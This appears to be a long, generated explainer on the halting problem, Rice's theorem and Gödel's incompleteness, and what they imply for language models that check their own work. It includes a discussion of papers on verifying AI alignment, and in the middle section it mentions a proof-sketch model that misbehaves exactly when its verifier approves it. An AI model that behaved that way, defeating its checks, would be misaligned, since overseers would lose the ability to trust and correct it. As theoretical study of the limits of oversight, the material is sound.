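# What the halting problem and undecidability imply for language models that check their own answers

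## What do the halting problem and Rice's theorem say?

The halting problem is to determine, from a program's text and its input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. No program can do this in every case, however fast the computer, and the proof takes only a few lines. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to nearly every other question about what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a zero, sorts lists correctly, or computes the same thing as some other program.

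Both results belong to computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what step-by-step procedures can and can't do. They matter for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people ask these models to write programs and proofs, and often then ask the same model whether its work is correct. A model used this way is a procedure for answering yes-or-no questions, and for some families of such questions no procedure is always right.

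### Programs that stop and programs that don't

A program, here, is a finite text of instructions in some programming language, and an input is another finite text. A program *halts* on an input if it finishes after some finite number of steps. Anyone can see that a program which prints "hello" and ends will halt, and that one which repeats an empty loop forever won't. This one is harder to call:

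```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
stop
```

It halts exactly if some even number from 4 upwards is not the sum of two primes, in other words if Goldbach's conjecture, an eighteenth-century claim about prime numbers, is false. So a reliable halting tester would settle Goldbach's conjecture, along with a great deal of other number theory, without anybody having to think about primes. (This doesn't prove that no such tester exists. It does suggest that one would be a remarkable thing to own.)

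Since programs are texts, one program can take another as its input. Alan Turing made this idea precise with the universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine and simulates it step by step (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Turing Machines*). A program can also take its own text as input. For example, a word counter can count the words in its own source code.

"Does program p halt on input x?" is an infinite family of questions, one for each pair of p and x. A class of yes-or-no questions is *decidable* if one program always stops and answers every question in it correctly. "Is n a prime number?" is decidable. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* gives another example, "does p finish on x within ten steps?", which a program can answer by running p on x for ten steps and checking whether it has finished.

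A class is *semi-decidable*, a weaker condition than decidability, if some program stops and outputs yes whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. Halting is semi-decidable because we can run the program and answer yes if it stops. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (Shiraishi, 2026) describes this method. Waiting can't show that a program will never halt, because a program that hasn't stopped yet might still stop later.

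### Why no program decides halting

The standard proof, which Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give in a paragraph, starts by supposing that somebody has written a perfect tester. Call it `halts(p, x)`. It always finishes, and it returns true if p halts on x and false if p doesn't. Now use it as a part in another program:

```
def contrary(p):
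    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

The program `contrary` takes a program p, uses the tester `halts` to check whether p halts when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. If `halts` exists, `contrary` is easy to write. When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` returns true and stops at once if `halts` returns false. Both answers are wrong, and `halts` has no third value to return, so a perfect tester cannot exist.

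Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century proof that no list can contain all the real numbers. Given any candidate tester, the argument also produces a specific program on which that tester fails. For example, a crude tester might run p on x for a million steps, then return true if p has stopped by then and false otherwise. When `contrary` uses this tester, the tester simulates `contrary`, and the simulated copy starts by running its own million-step simulation, which can't finish within the limit. The tester therefore wrongly returns false, and `contrary` stops a little after step one million. Raising the limit to a billion steps moves the failure to a little after step one billion.

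A candidate can avoid a wrong verdict on `contrary` by never returning a verdict, or by returning a third output such as "not settled". The theorem rules out only a program that always finishes with a definite and correct answer.

In *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics*, Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues (2017) identify three ingredients that make the trick possible: programs can serve as data for other programs, the computation can use unlimited memory, and the system can negate, turning a yes into a no. They also quote the physicist Charles Bennett, who wrote that a universal computer able to foresee its own halting "could be programmed to contradict itself".

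Hamkins and Nenu point out that the argument works for Turing machines, register machines and essentially any other notion of computation, so the choice of programming language doesn't matter. In each case, the argument is about programs of that same kind. In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Turing each proposed a definition of what a mechanical method can compute, and the definitions turned out to be equivalent. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that they capture everything anyone would call a mechanical method.

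Turing (1936) proved a result close to the halting theorem, which textbooks usually credit to him. The paper, *On Computable Numbers*, addressed the *Entscheidungsproblem*, David Hilbert's call for a mechanical method to tell which formulas of logic are provable, and proved that no such method exists. Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor the argument above in the paper. The word "halt" doesn't appear, and Turing designed the machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. But Turing did prove that no program can tell, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a certain symbol. The halting theorem follows easily if stopping is treated as printing a special symbol. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and the name "halting problem" comes from Martin Davis's 1958 book.

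If a class and its complement are both semi-decidable, then the class is decidable, because we can alternate steps of the two procedures until one returns yes, which must eventually happen. Halting is semi-decidable but not decidable, so *non*-halting isn't even semi-decidable. This means that no procedure can eventually confirm every program that runs forever without also wrongly confirming at least one that halts.

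### Rice's theorem

A *semantic property* is a property of what a program does when run, not how its text is written. For example, returning the square of any number it receives is a semantic property of a program, while having fewer than 100 lines is a property of its text, which a line counter can decide. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) draws the same contrast, using as its non-semantic example whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting them.

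Under Rice's theorem, no program can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given nontrivial semantic property. Here a property is semantic if it depends only on which output a program gives for each input, with running forever counted as giving no output. It is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't.

The proof is a *reduction*: a mechanical way of translating each question of one class into a question of another, so that a method for the second class would also solve the first. Here the first class is halting. Suppose somebody has a program `has_property` that decides some non-trivial semantic property. Consider a program that loops forever on every input, and assume for now that it lacks the property. Some other program must have it, since the property isn't trivial. Call that one `example`. Now take any program M and input w, and write down this new program:

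```
def t(x):
    run M on w, and ignore the result
    return example(x)
```

If M halts on w, then `t` gets past its first line and from there on behaves exactly like `example`, so `t` has the property. If M doesn't halt on w, then `t` never gets past the first line, whatever x is. It then behaves like the program that always loops, so it lacks the property. Either way, `has_property(t)` is true exactly when M halts on w. That would decide halting, which is impossible, so `has_property` can't exist. (If the always-looping program does *have* the property, run the same argument on the opposite property. A decider for one is a decider for the other with its answers swapped.)

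The reduction writes out the text of `t` and passes it to the supposed decider without ever running `t`, so it doesn't matter that `t` might never finish. If the property is squaring the input, for example, `t` takes an input x, runs M on w, and then returns x times x. Anyone who can certify that `t` is a correct squaring program has therefore shown that M halts on w.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the result for sets of numbers that a program can list. If some but not all such sets have a property, no effective general method can decide from a program whether the set it lists has that property. Rice then adds, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The theorem rules out a single method for all programs, but it allows methods that handle many programs, or all programs of some restricted kind.

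However, Rice proved that restricting programs to those that always finish does not make their behaviour decidable. For example, let `u(n)` run M on w for n steps and return 0 if M has stopped by then, and 1 if it hasn't. This program finishes on every input, and it returns 0 for some n exactly when M halts on w. So deciding whether an always-finishing program ever returns 0 is as hard as the halting problem. Rice noted that even restricting programs to the primitive recursive functions, roughly those whose loops all have a length fixed in advance, doesn't help.

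Some questions about running programs fall outside Rice's theorem and are decidable. One example is whether a program finishes on a given input within ten steps. Two programs with identical outputs can differ in speed, so this isn't a property of inputs and outputs alone.

### A single question is never undecidable

Undecidability is a property of classes of questions. For any single yes-or-no question, such as whether the Goldbach program above halts, some program gives the correct answer. It is either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no", even if nobody can say which.

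The definition permits this. Shiraishi stresses that decidability requires only that a suitable program exist, not that anyone can construct it. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper, extends the point to any finite list of questions. For ν yes-or-no questions there are 2^ν possible lists of answers. Each list has a program that simply prints it, and one of those programs is right, so only an infinite class of questions can be undecidable.

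Halting questions can be very hard to answer even for a finite class of machines. For any fixed number of internal states, there are finitely many Turing machines that write only two symbols and start on a blank tape, so their halting questions form a decidable class. The *busy beaver* value for that number of states is the most steps any of these machines takes before halting, and finding it requires determining which of them never halt. Mathematicians established the five-state value only in 2024, and the six-state value is still unknown.

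No theorem so far rules out a language model correctly answering whether one particular program halts, but no program can answer every such question correctly. Writers on AI safety sometimes blur this distinction. Gumbau Mezquita states that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of a general enough AI system is undecidable. By Rice's theorem, this is true for a verifier that must handle every possible program. It is false for one fixed system and one fixed property, because the answer is either yes or no, and a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will be correct. Elsewhere in the paper, Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that someone could verify one fixed structure at one moment.

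### Unprovable statements are something else

Mathematicians also use "undecidable" for a single statement that a given set of axioms neither proves nor refutes. The survey *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) opens by separating the two senses. A clearer word for the second is *independent*.

Independence is always relative to a *formal system*, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference explicit enough that a program can check whether a text is a valid proof. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that any consistent formal system that can do a modest amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

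The halting problem quickly gives nearly the same result. Suppose a formal system proves nothing false about halting, and for every M and w it proves either "M halts on w" or "M does not halt on w". Then a program could test for halting by going through all possible texts in order of length, checking whether each is a valid proof, and stopping when it finds a proof of either statement. By assumption, the search would always end with the correct answer. But no halting tester exists, so for some M and w the system proves neither statement. In that case M runs forever on w, because if it halted, a record of its run would amount to a proof that it halts. *Projected Entangled Pair States* adds that for an undecidable class of questions, any consistent system of this kind that can state the questions proves neither answer to infinitely many of them.

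Any statement that one system can't prove is provable in another, if only by adding it as an axiom. Incompleteness therefore doesn't make any truth unprovable in an absolute sense, a common misreading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns against. The theorem also doesn't apply to every system. The arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is decidable and complete, meaning that it proves or refutes each of its statements. And an independent statement can still have a definite answer. Aaronson's *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?* makes this point about whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Even if the usual axioms turned out not to settle the question, a fast method would still either exist or not exist.

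A class can be decidable even when one of its members is independent. Shiraishi gives an example from quantum physics. A grid of interacting quantum particles is "frustration-free" if one state of the grid minimises the energy of every local interaction at once. The problem is to decide whether this holds for grids of every size. Shiraishi proves that, for particles with a fixed number d of basic states, there is a cutoff size such that if the property holds at that size, it holds at all sizes. The class is therefore decidable by checking one finite grid.

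But Shiraishi also encodes into the particles' interactions a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. That grid is frustration-free exactly if ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's *second* theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if ZFC is consistent, the grid is frustration-free and ZFC can't prove it. The two results are compatible because the deciding program exists, but ZFC can't prove which program it is. No algorithm computes the cutoff for every d, and for this d there is no particular number that ZFC can prove is large enough.

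### Sound checkers, complete checkers and certificates

A *checker* is any procedure, a language model included, that judges whether an output is correct. It is *sound* if every definite verdict it gives is right, though it may decline to give one. It is *complete* if it gives a definite verdict on every case. (This is a cousin of the completeness of a formal system, with proofs and refutations in place of verdicts.)

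The million-step tester described above is complete because it returns "doesn't halt" whenever time runs out, but it isn't sound, since some programs need a million and one steps. If it declined to answer when time ran out, it would be sound but no longer complete. In these terms, the halting theorem is that no program that always finishes is both sound and complete for halting. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a designer may also have to give up tractability, meaning an answer in a practical amount of time, because a class can be decidable and still take far too long to decide.

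A *certificate* is evidence delivered with an answer that a simple program can check. For example, x = 1766319049 and y = 226153980 show that x² − 61y² = 1 has a solution in positive whole numbers. Finding that pair by trial would take a very long time, but anyone can check it with a few multiplications, without trusting whoever found it. A formal proof is also a certificate, since checking a proof line by line is mechanical even where finding one isn't. Programs called proof assistants do this checking.

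If a program halts, the number of steps it takes is a certificate, which anyone can check by running the program for that many steps. Many programs that run forever also have certificates, such as a proof that the machine has returned to an earlier configuration and so must repeat itself. But no single sound checker accepts a certificate for every non-halting program. If one did, a search through all possible certificates would eventually confirm that any given non-halting program runs forever, and non-halting would be semi-decidable, which it isn't.

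### How a language model answers and judges

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, start from the informal definition that most of the technical literature uses: for any text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and also to a special end marker. The probability of a whole text $y_1 \cdots y_T$ is then a product,

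$$p(y_1 \cdots y_T) = p(\text{end} \mid y_1 \cdots y_T)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1 \cdots y_{t-1}).$$

To produce an answer, software feeds the user's question to the model, picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. It repeats this until it picks the end marker or reaches a preset *budget*, a limit on tokens or time.

Without a limit on output length, a language model is not guaranteed to stop in general. Cotterell and colleagues give a toy model that writes only the letters H and T. Its first letter is H or T with equal chance. If it starts with H, it writes H forever. After each T, it either writes another T or stops, with equal chance. Half of its runs therefore never stop.

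*Self-verification* is a language model judging whether its own answer is correct. In the simplest arrangement, the software puts the question and answer back into the model's input with a request for a verdict, which the model generates token by token, as it did the answer. To *abstain* is to decline to give a definite answer, for example by writing "I don't know". The model assigns a probability to those words as it does to any other string of tokens, and nothing in the definition of a language model makes that probability high when the model can't settle the question.

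## Do the theorems apply to a finite language model that judges itself?

A real language model has finite memory and time, which makes a large difference to questions about the model itself but very little to the questions people ask it. This finiteness is one reason to doubt that the theorems matter here, since the proofs so far concern programs with unlimited memory and time. Another is that judging its own answer might be a special case, harder or easier than judging someone else's.

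### Questions about a bounded model

A model produces each token with a forward pass, a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and similar operations that always finishes. A model with fixed weights and a token budget therefore always stops, and in principle we can find out whether it ever writes a certain sentence by running it on every possible input. If the software picks tokens at random, each input has many possible outputs, but the number is still finite.

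Nobody will ever get through that list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of one million tokens, there are about

$$(10^5)^{1{,}000{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000{,}000}$$

inputs. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second for ten billion years would cover fewer than $10^{36}$. Even the window of 256,000 tokens that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give as a realistic example allows about $10^{1{,}280{,}000}$.

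Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, build their argument on this difference between arbitrary and bounded systems. They assume a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can determine, for an arbitrary AI model, whether the judge would approve everything the model does. In their proof sketch, a model closely related to `contrary` runs the verifier on itself and misbehaves exactly if the verifier approves it. The question becomes decidable for models built to always halt. If inputs have L bits, one can run the model on all $2^L$ inputs and apply the judge to each output. Melo and colleagues call this intractable, and suggest that a useful guarantee should take something like $2^{80}$ steps, not $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$.

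They also describe a less demanding arrangement, in which the system runs the judge on each output as it appears and replaces anything the judge rejects with a fixed output that it accepts. Every final output then passes, whatever the model's weights are. But the judge has to be a program that always finishes. Such a program can check whether a text is under 500 words, but Rice's theorem rules out one that is always right about whether a program is correct on every input.

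One of their claims is too pessimistic. They argue that checking a finite computer takes a much bigger computer, which would need a bigger one still. But a deterministic machine with M bits of memory has only $2^M$ configurations, so if it is still running after $2^M$ steps it has repeated one and will never stop. A checker needs room for a copy of the machine and a step counter, roughly twice the memory. It is the running time that explodes. (The diagonal argument does no harm here. A `contrary` built around this checker needs more than M bits itself, so it falls outside the class that the checker covers.)

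### What transformers can compute

Nearly every large language model is a *transformer*, a neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position takes in a weighted mix of information from other positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that what such a network can compute depends on how one idealises it. The two most important choices are how many bits each number gets and whether the model may use *chain of thought*, which means writing intermediate tokens and reading them back.

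*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that without chain of thought, transformers with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per number can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class that shallow circuits can handle. Such circuits can't tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones. With T tokens of chain of thought, transformers of this kind can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can. If the number of tokens can grow polynomially with the input, and the number of bits per number also grows slightly, they can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those that some program solves in polynomial time. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits this result to Merrill and Sabharwal.

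A system is *Turing-complete* if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation a program can. Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that transformers are Turing-complete if their numbers may have unlimited precision, and noted that with fixed precision they are not. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) notes that the models it tested use 16-bit numbers and are therefore not Turing-complete. The precision required is small. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), it grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the running time, which for $10^{18}$ steps is about six bits, times some constant. But it still grows with the running time, whereas a finished model's precision is fixed.

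Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, show what goes wrong. They prove that one fixed finite-precision transformer can't do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with chain of thought. Take a sum and insert "+1" into it n times. The right answer is different for every n. But with a fixed number of digits, the codes that mark each token's position eventually repeat and small attention weights round to zero, so on long enough inputs the model loses track of how many copies there are. (Other researchers have proved constant-size transformers Turing-complete under different assumptions, so "are transformers Turing-complete?" has no single answer.)

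The theorems can apply once a language model is given a memory and run in a loop. Qiao and colleagues prove that for any Turing machine there is an agent that computes the same thing, built from finite-precision transformers, a memory and simple tools called in a loop. Melo and colleagues had already warned that a language model that always halts can become part of a system that doesn't, if a program calls it repeatedly until some condition holds.

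Whether we can decide if the agent stops depends on how much the loop can carry from one call to the next. If it carries only a bounded amount of text, the agent has finitely many configurations, so the question remains decidable in principle. If the agent can write to unlimited memory, Qiao and colleagues' result applies, and no method decides halting for all such agents. As a remedy, Melo and colleagues propose a step budget, enforced by a global counter that ends the run after a set number of steps.

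### Questions put to the model

The four-line Goldbach program fits into any context window. Whether it halts depends on whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, regardless of the size of the model reading it. People often ask finite models questions of this kind, such as whether a loop terminates or whether a function returns the right result for every input.

One reply is that the context window bounds the questions too. Only finitely many programs fit into it, and every finite class is decidable, so a checker that is right about all of them must exist. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, accept this, but their proof shows why it is little comfort. For any undecidable class of outputs and any length n, some program correctly determines which outputs up to that length belong to the class, but no algorithm produces that program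 from n. Such an algorithm would make the class decidable, because we could measure the length of any output w, build the checker for that length, and run it on w.

If we knew how many programs of at most n bits halt when run without input, we could determine which ones do. We would run them all in parallel until that many had stopped, and the rest would never stop. The number is smaller than $2^{n+1}$, so it fits in n + 1 bits, and the checker that uses it is a short program. However, no algorithm can find the number for every n. The checker would also be impractically slow, because it has to wait for the slowest program that halts. A table listing every answer would be fast to use, but it could have nearly $2^{n+1}$ entries.

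Amer and colleagues add that their result doesn't show that any particular bounded checker doesn't exist or would need a lot of computation. It does limit what developers can expect from scaling. A procedure that takes a limit on program length and produces a trained model is itself an algorithm, at least if a computer could in principle have generated the training data. So for at least one limit, it must fail to produce a model that is right about every program within that limit, and the proof doesn't identify which limit.

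The diagonal argument also has a finite version, which sets a minimum running time instead of proving impossibility. Suppose a tester always correctly answers "does p, given its own text, stop within T steps?", and always takes less than half of T steps. We can build `contrary` around this tester, so that it loops forever on a yes and stops on a no. When `contrary` is given its own text, it stops well within T steps if the tester returns no, and never stops if the tester returns yes. Both answers are wrong, so no such tester exists, and in the worst case no general method is much quicker than running the program. The question can be short even when T is huge, since $10^{100}$ takes only a few characters to write.

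To aim this argument at one particular model, `contrary` has to contain the model. A model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, while a million tokens of text come to a few megabytes, so the program doesn't fit into the model's own window. But a script that calls the model over the internet is short:

```
source = the text of this script
if model("Does this script halt? " + source) == "yes":
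    loop forever
else:
    stop
```

Suppose a script asks the model whether the script will halt, then does the opposite of what the model predicts. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a yes or no will be wrong. If it answers "I don't know", the script stops and the model hasn't made a mistake. If the software picks tokens at random, the script and a user may get different answers, and the user's could be right by luck.

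### What a system can prove about itself

The second doubt concerns the script's use of self-reference. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, observes that nobody had to build self-reference into language models, because they gained the ability to discuss themselves as a by-product of training on everything else. Aaronson adds that the most famous uses of self-reference in logic are proofs that some method or system can't exist.

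Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is one of these. Let F be a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, coded as numbers. Gödel constructed a sentence G that F proves to be equivalent to "F does not prove G". F can't prove G, because a proof of G would be a finite text that F could verify. F would then also prove "F proves G", which contradicts G. This argument is simple enough to carry out inside F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved "F is consistent", it would prove G, which is impossible. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

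Martin Löb proved a more general theorem in 1955. One might hope that F could at least vouch for its own proofs of some particular sentence P, by proving "if F proves P, then P is true". Löb's theorem is that F proves this only when it already proves P. The result follows from Gödel's:

1. Suppose F proves "if F proves P, then P".
2. Add "not P" to F as an axiom. The larger system then proves that F doesn't prove P.
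3. That amounts to proving the larger system's own consistency, because deriving a contradiction from F plus "not P" is the same as proving P in F.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So F plus "not P" is inconsistent, and therefore F proves P.

If P is "0 = 1", Löb's theorem gives back Gödel's.

So F can't prove that all its proofs can be trusted, but it can still check them one at a time. Given a particular text, F can prove that it is or isn't a valid proof of P, since checking a proof is mechanical. For any fixed number N, a consistent F can also prove that no proof of up to N symbols ends in a contradiction, by going through all of them. But it can't prove the single statement that this holds for every N.

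A language model that reviews one of its answers is doing the one-at-a-time kind of checking, and neither theorem implies that this is harder when the model wrote the answer itself. If the answer is a program, judging its correctness is exactly as hard as it would be if someone else had written it. A language model also resembles F only loosely. It can produce the sentence "my answers are always correct" as easily as any other, and it can contradict in one conversation what it wrote in another, in which case a theorem about consistent systems doesn't apply to it.

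### Two papers that conclude more

Gumbau Mezquita's 2026 paper on the "unverifiability" of artificial general intelligence (AGI) uses Gödel's theorems as well as Rice's. It argues that in any framework fit for reasoning about an AGI, some true statements about the AGI's safety can't be proved. The argument assumes that the AGI is Turing-complete, so a framework for describing it must include Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A single model with fixed precision and a bounded context window isn't Turing-complete. Whether such a model ever writes a given sentence is a finite calculation, and the result of any finite calculation can be proved in Peano arithmetic, though the shortest proof may be extremely long.

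Gumbau Mezquita also replies directly to Melo and colleagues, arguing that restricting AI to finite, halting systems doesn't help because a guarantee has to cover every finite configuration the system might turn into. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the logical sentences that hold in every finite structure. (For any machine, one can write a sentence describing a complete record of its run, and a finite record exists exactly if the machine halts.) This is correct, but it doesn't contradict Melo and colleagues' decidable case, which checks one bounded system at a time. Trakhtenbrot's theorem covers structures of every finite size, and there are infinitely many of those, just as there are infinitely many outputs of finite length.

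The boldest claim is about systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita considers a rule that turns every program into its next version, and a property such as "always finishes". If the rule makes at least one program lose the property and meets some milder conditions, Gumbau Mezquita proves, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the current and next versions both have the property or both lack it. Gumbau Mezquita then infers that nobody can certify lasting safety for a system unless its behaviour has stopped changing.

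A self-modifying system can keep changing its behaviour forever and still provably finish every time it runs. Suppose each new version first runs the old one on inputs 0 and 1. If the two outputs are equal, the new version returns that output plus one. If they differ, it loops forever. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, because a program that returns its input always finishes, but its next version never does. A system that starts as "always return 0", however, becomes "always return 1", then "always return 2", and so on, and every version provably finishes. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all self-modifying programs, but a designer can still allow only those modifications that come with a proof.

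The paper also argues that an adequate supervisor for an AGI must itself be an AGI and so needs a supervisor of its own. Certificates weaken this argument because a small program can check a proof about a far more complicated program.

Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, concludes that no finite system, including an AI system, can produce by itself the theorem that states its own limits. Buono adds that if consciousness requires recognising such limits, no finite system is fully conscious. The main theorem assumes that the system is consistent and expressive enough to encode statements about its own derivations. Buono represents a language model as a huge table with one rule for each context, where each rule appends the most likely next token. An appendix concedes that practical models probably aren't expressive enough to meet the second assumption, in which case the main theorem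 doesn't cover them. But Buono also claims, in a separate theorem, that the result holds for every finite system, whatever its expressive power.

The proof of that broader theorem is wrong. It assumes that a system containing a representation of itself would need infinitely many levels, and any program that reads its own source code is a counterexample. The conclusion is also false, because Peano arithmetic proves a theorem about its own limits, namely "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then it does not prove G".

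Buono's main theorem also relies on the mistaken claim that enumerating all of a system's derivations lets us decide whether it can derive a given statement. Enumeration shows only that derivability is semi-decidable, and it is known to be undecidable for consistent systems with enough arithmetic. Gödel's argument doesn't need decidability here, so the theorem can be repaired, but the result is essentially Gödel's first theorem. Buono also applies the theorem to a language model paired with a proof assistant, where it does hold, as a fact about the proof assistant's logic.

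### Checking one's own reading of the rules

Self-checking can also be decidable but take too much computation to be practical. In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, a paper from the computational linguistics conference EACL, Young (2026) studies how hard it is for an AI system to verify that it has a consistent reading of the rules it is supposed to follow. In Young's simplified model, the rules contain n ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and constraints on which meanings can go together. The system must determine whether some choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints.

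Young's example has three terms, each with two possible meanings. "Helpful" means giving users what they request or serving their best interests. "Honest" means not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Privacy" means not sharing data externally or not recording conversations. If "helpful" means giving users what they request, "privacy" cannot mean not recording conversations. If "honest" means actively correcting misconceptions, "helpful" must mean serving users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints.

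With n terms there are $2^n$ combinations, and Young proves that the problem is *NP-complete*. A proposed solution is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly, and no one has found a fast method for any of them. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about true-or-false variables, into the model by turning each variable into an ambiguous term and each logical clause into a constraint.

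Young infers that a system which responds quickly to a complex set of rules can't have verified its reading completely. The inference depends on P ≠ NP, which is still unproved, and it concerns the worst case. Eight combinations can be checked almost instantly, and existing software often solves very large instances with a convenient structure. The difficulty also has little to do with judging oneself, since an outside auditor given the same terms and constraints would face the same search. A system that has already settled on a reading can quickly check it against the constraints.

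A consistent reading of the rules may not be the one their writer intended. Young therefore poses a second problem, whether all the valid readings agree on the terms that matter for safety, and conjectures that it is harder than the first. In the three-term example, the valid readings disagree on every term, so an assistant couldn't learn from a successful consistency check whether it may record the conversation. Young advises a system in this position to stop or ask a human operator.

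## For which kinds of output can a checker always be right?

Rice's theorem is about programs, but people also want to check the sums, summaries and answers about history that language models give them. Amer and colleagues give a condition that applies to every kind of output. If a model can produce any string of characters, a checker that rejects every bad output and accepts every good one exists exactly when the set of bad outputs is decidable.

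### The exact-checker theorem

In their setup, the model is a program that takes a prompt and a random seed, always finishes, and returns a string. For every string, some prompt and seed lead to it. The bad outputs form a fixed set B. A checker is a program that reads a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects. It is *exact* if, for every prompt, it is right about everything the model can output in reply. (Since B is a fixed set of strings, each output has to be good or bad on its own. "Yes" is neither until we know the question, but "91 is prime" is bad whatever the prompt was.)

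One half of the proof is immediate. If some program decides B, the checker can run that program on the output and ignore the prompt. For the other half, suppose that an exact checker exists. Then the following program decides whether any given string w is bad:

1. Go through all pairs of a prompt and a seed in a fixed order, and run the model on each.
2. Stop at the first pair for which the model outputs w. The search always ends, because every run finishes and some pair leads to w.
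3. Give the checker that prompt together with w, and return its verdict.

The verdict is right, because w really is something the model outputs on that prompt. So B is decidable.

If B is undecidable, every checker is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If the program built from a checker in the three steps above were wrong on only finitely many strings, a longer program could include a list of those strings and reverse the verdict on each. This longer program would exist even if nobody knew the list, and it would decide B, which is impossible.

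When no checker can always tell good outputs from bad ones, a checker that rejects every bad output also rejects infinitely many good ones, and one that accepts every good output also accepts infinitely many bad ones. The number of possible errors doesn't determine how often a checker errs in ordinary use.

The theorem assumes that a model can produce every string, so it doesn't apply to a model with a limit on output length. But a weaker assumption is enough to make an exact checker impossible. If a model writes only programs like `t` in the proof of Rice's theorem, but can write one for every machine M and input w, an exact checker for its outputs would decide halting.

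### Checkers that are language models

The proof assumes only that the checker always finishes. A language model with a token budget always finishes, whether it checks another model's answer or its own. More training data or a longer chain of thought may reduce its errors, but neither can make it always right if B is undecidable.

Randomness can't make a checker for an undecidable B always right either. A model that picks tokens at random may accept an answer on one run and reject it on the next. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable B, every randomised checker that always finishes has some output on which it is wrong with probability at least one half. Suppose such a checker was wrong less than half the time on every output. For any one output, it can use only finitely many sequences of coin tosses before it finishes, so a program could go through them all, work out the exact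 probability of rejection, and return the more likely verdict. That program would be an exact checker with no randomness, which can't exist because B is undecidable. Taking a majority vote over a hundred verdicts doesn't help, because the whole procedure is another randomised checker.

Even when a rule is simple, it can be impossible to verify every checker meant to enforce it. Let B be the set of texts that contain the word "guarantee". Any text editor can find the word, but no program can decide, from the code of an arbitrary checker, whether that checker rejects every text in B. Take a machine M and write a checker that accepts a text of n characters exactly if M halts within n steps. If M never halts, the checker rejects every text, including all of B. If M halts after s steps, the checker accepts every text of at least s characters, including some that contain the word. A program that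 could distinguish these cases for every M would solve the halting problem. One can still prove that a particular checker, such as a plain word search, is right.

### Four kinds of claim

The easiest rules to enforce concern the form of a text. To check for banned phrases, a program reads the text once from left to right and keeps track of which phrases it might be in the middle of. The same method can enforce some rules that depend on context, such as a ban on one word unless a certain other word comes right after it. Checking whether every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket takes more memory, because the program has to count the open ones, but this question is decidable too.

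Arithmetic without multiplication is the decidable system mentioned earlier. Its claims about whole numbers use only addition, comparison, the usual logical connectives and the phrases "for every" and "there is". An example is that stamps of 3 and 5 cents can make up every amount from 8 cents upwards:

$$\text{for every } n \ge 8 \text{ there are } a, b \text{ with } n = (a+a+a) + (b+b+b+b+b).$$

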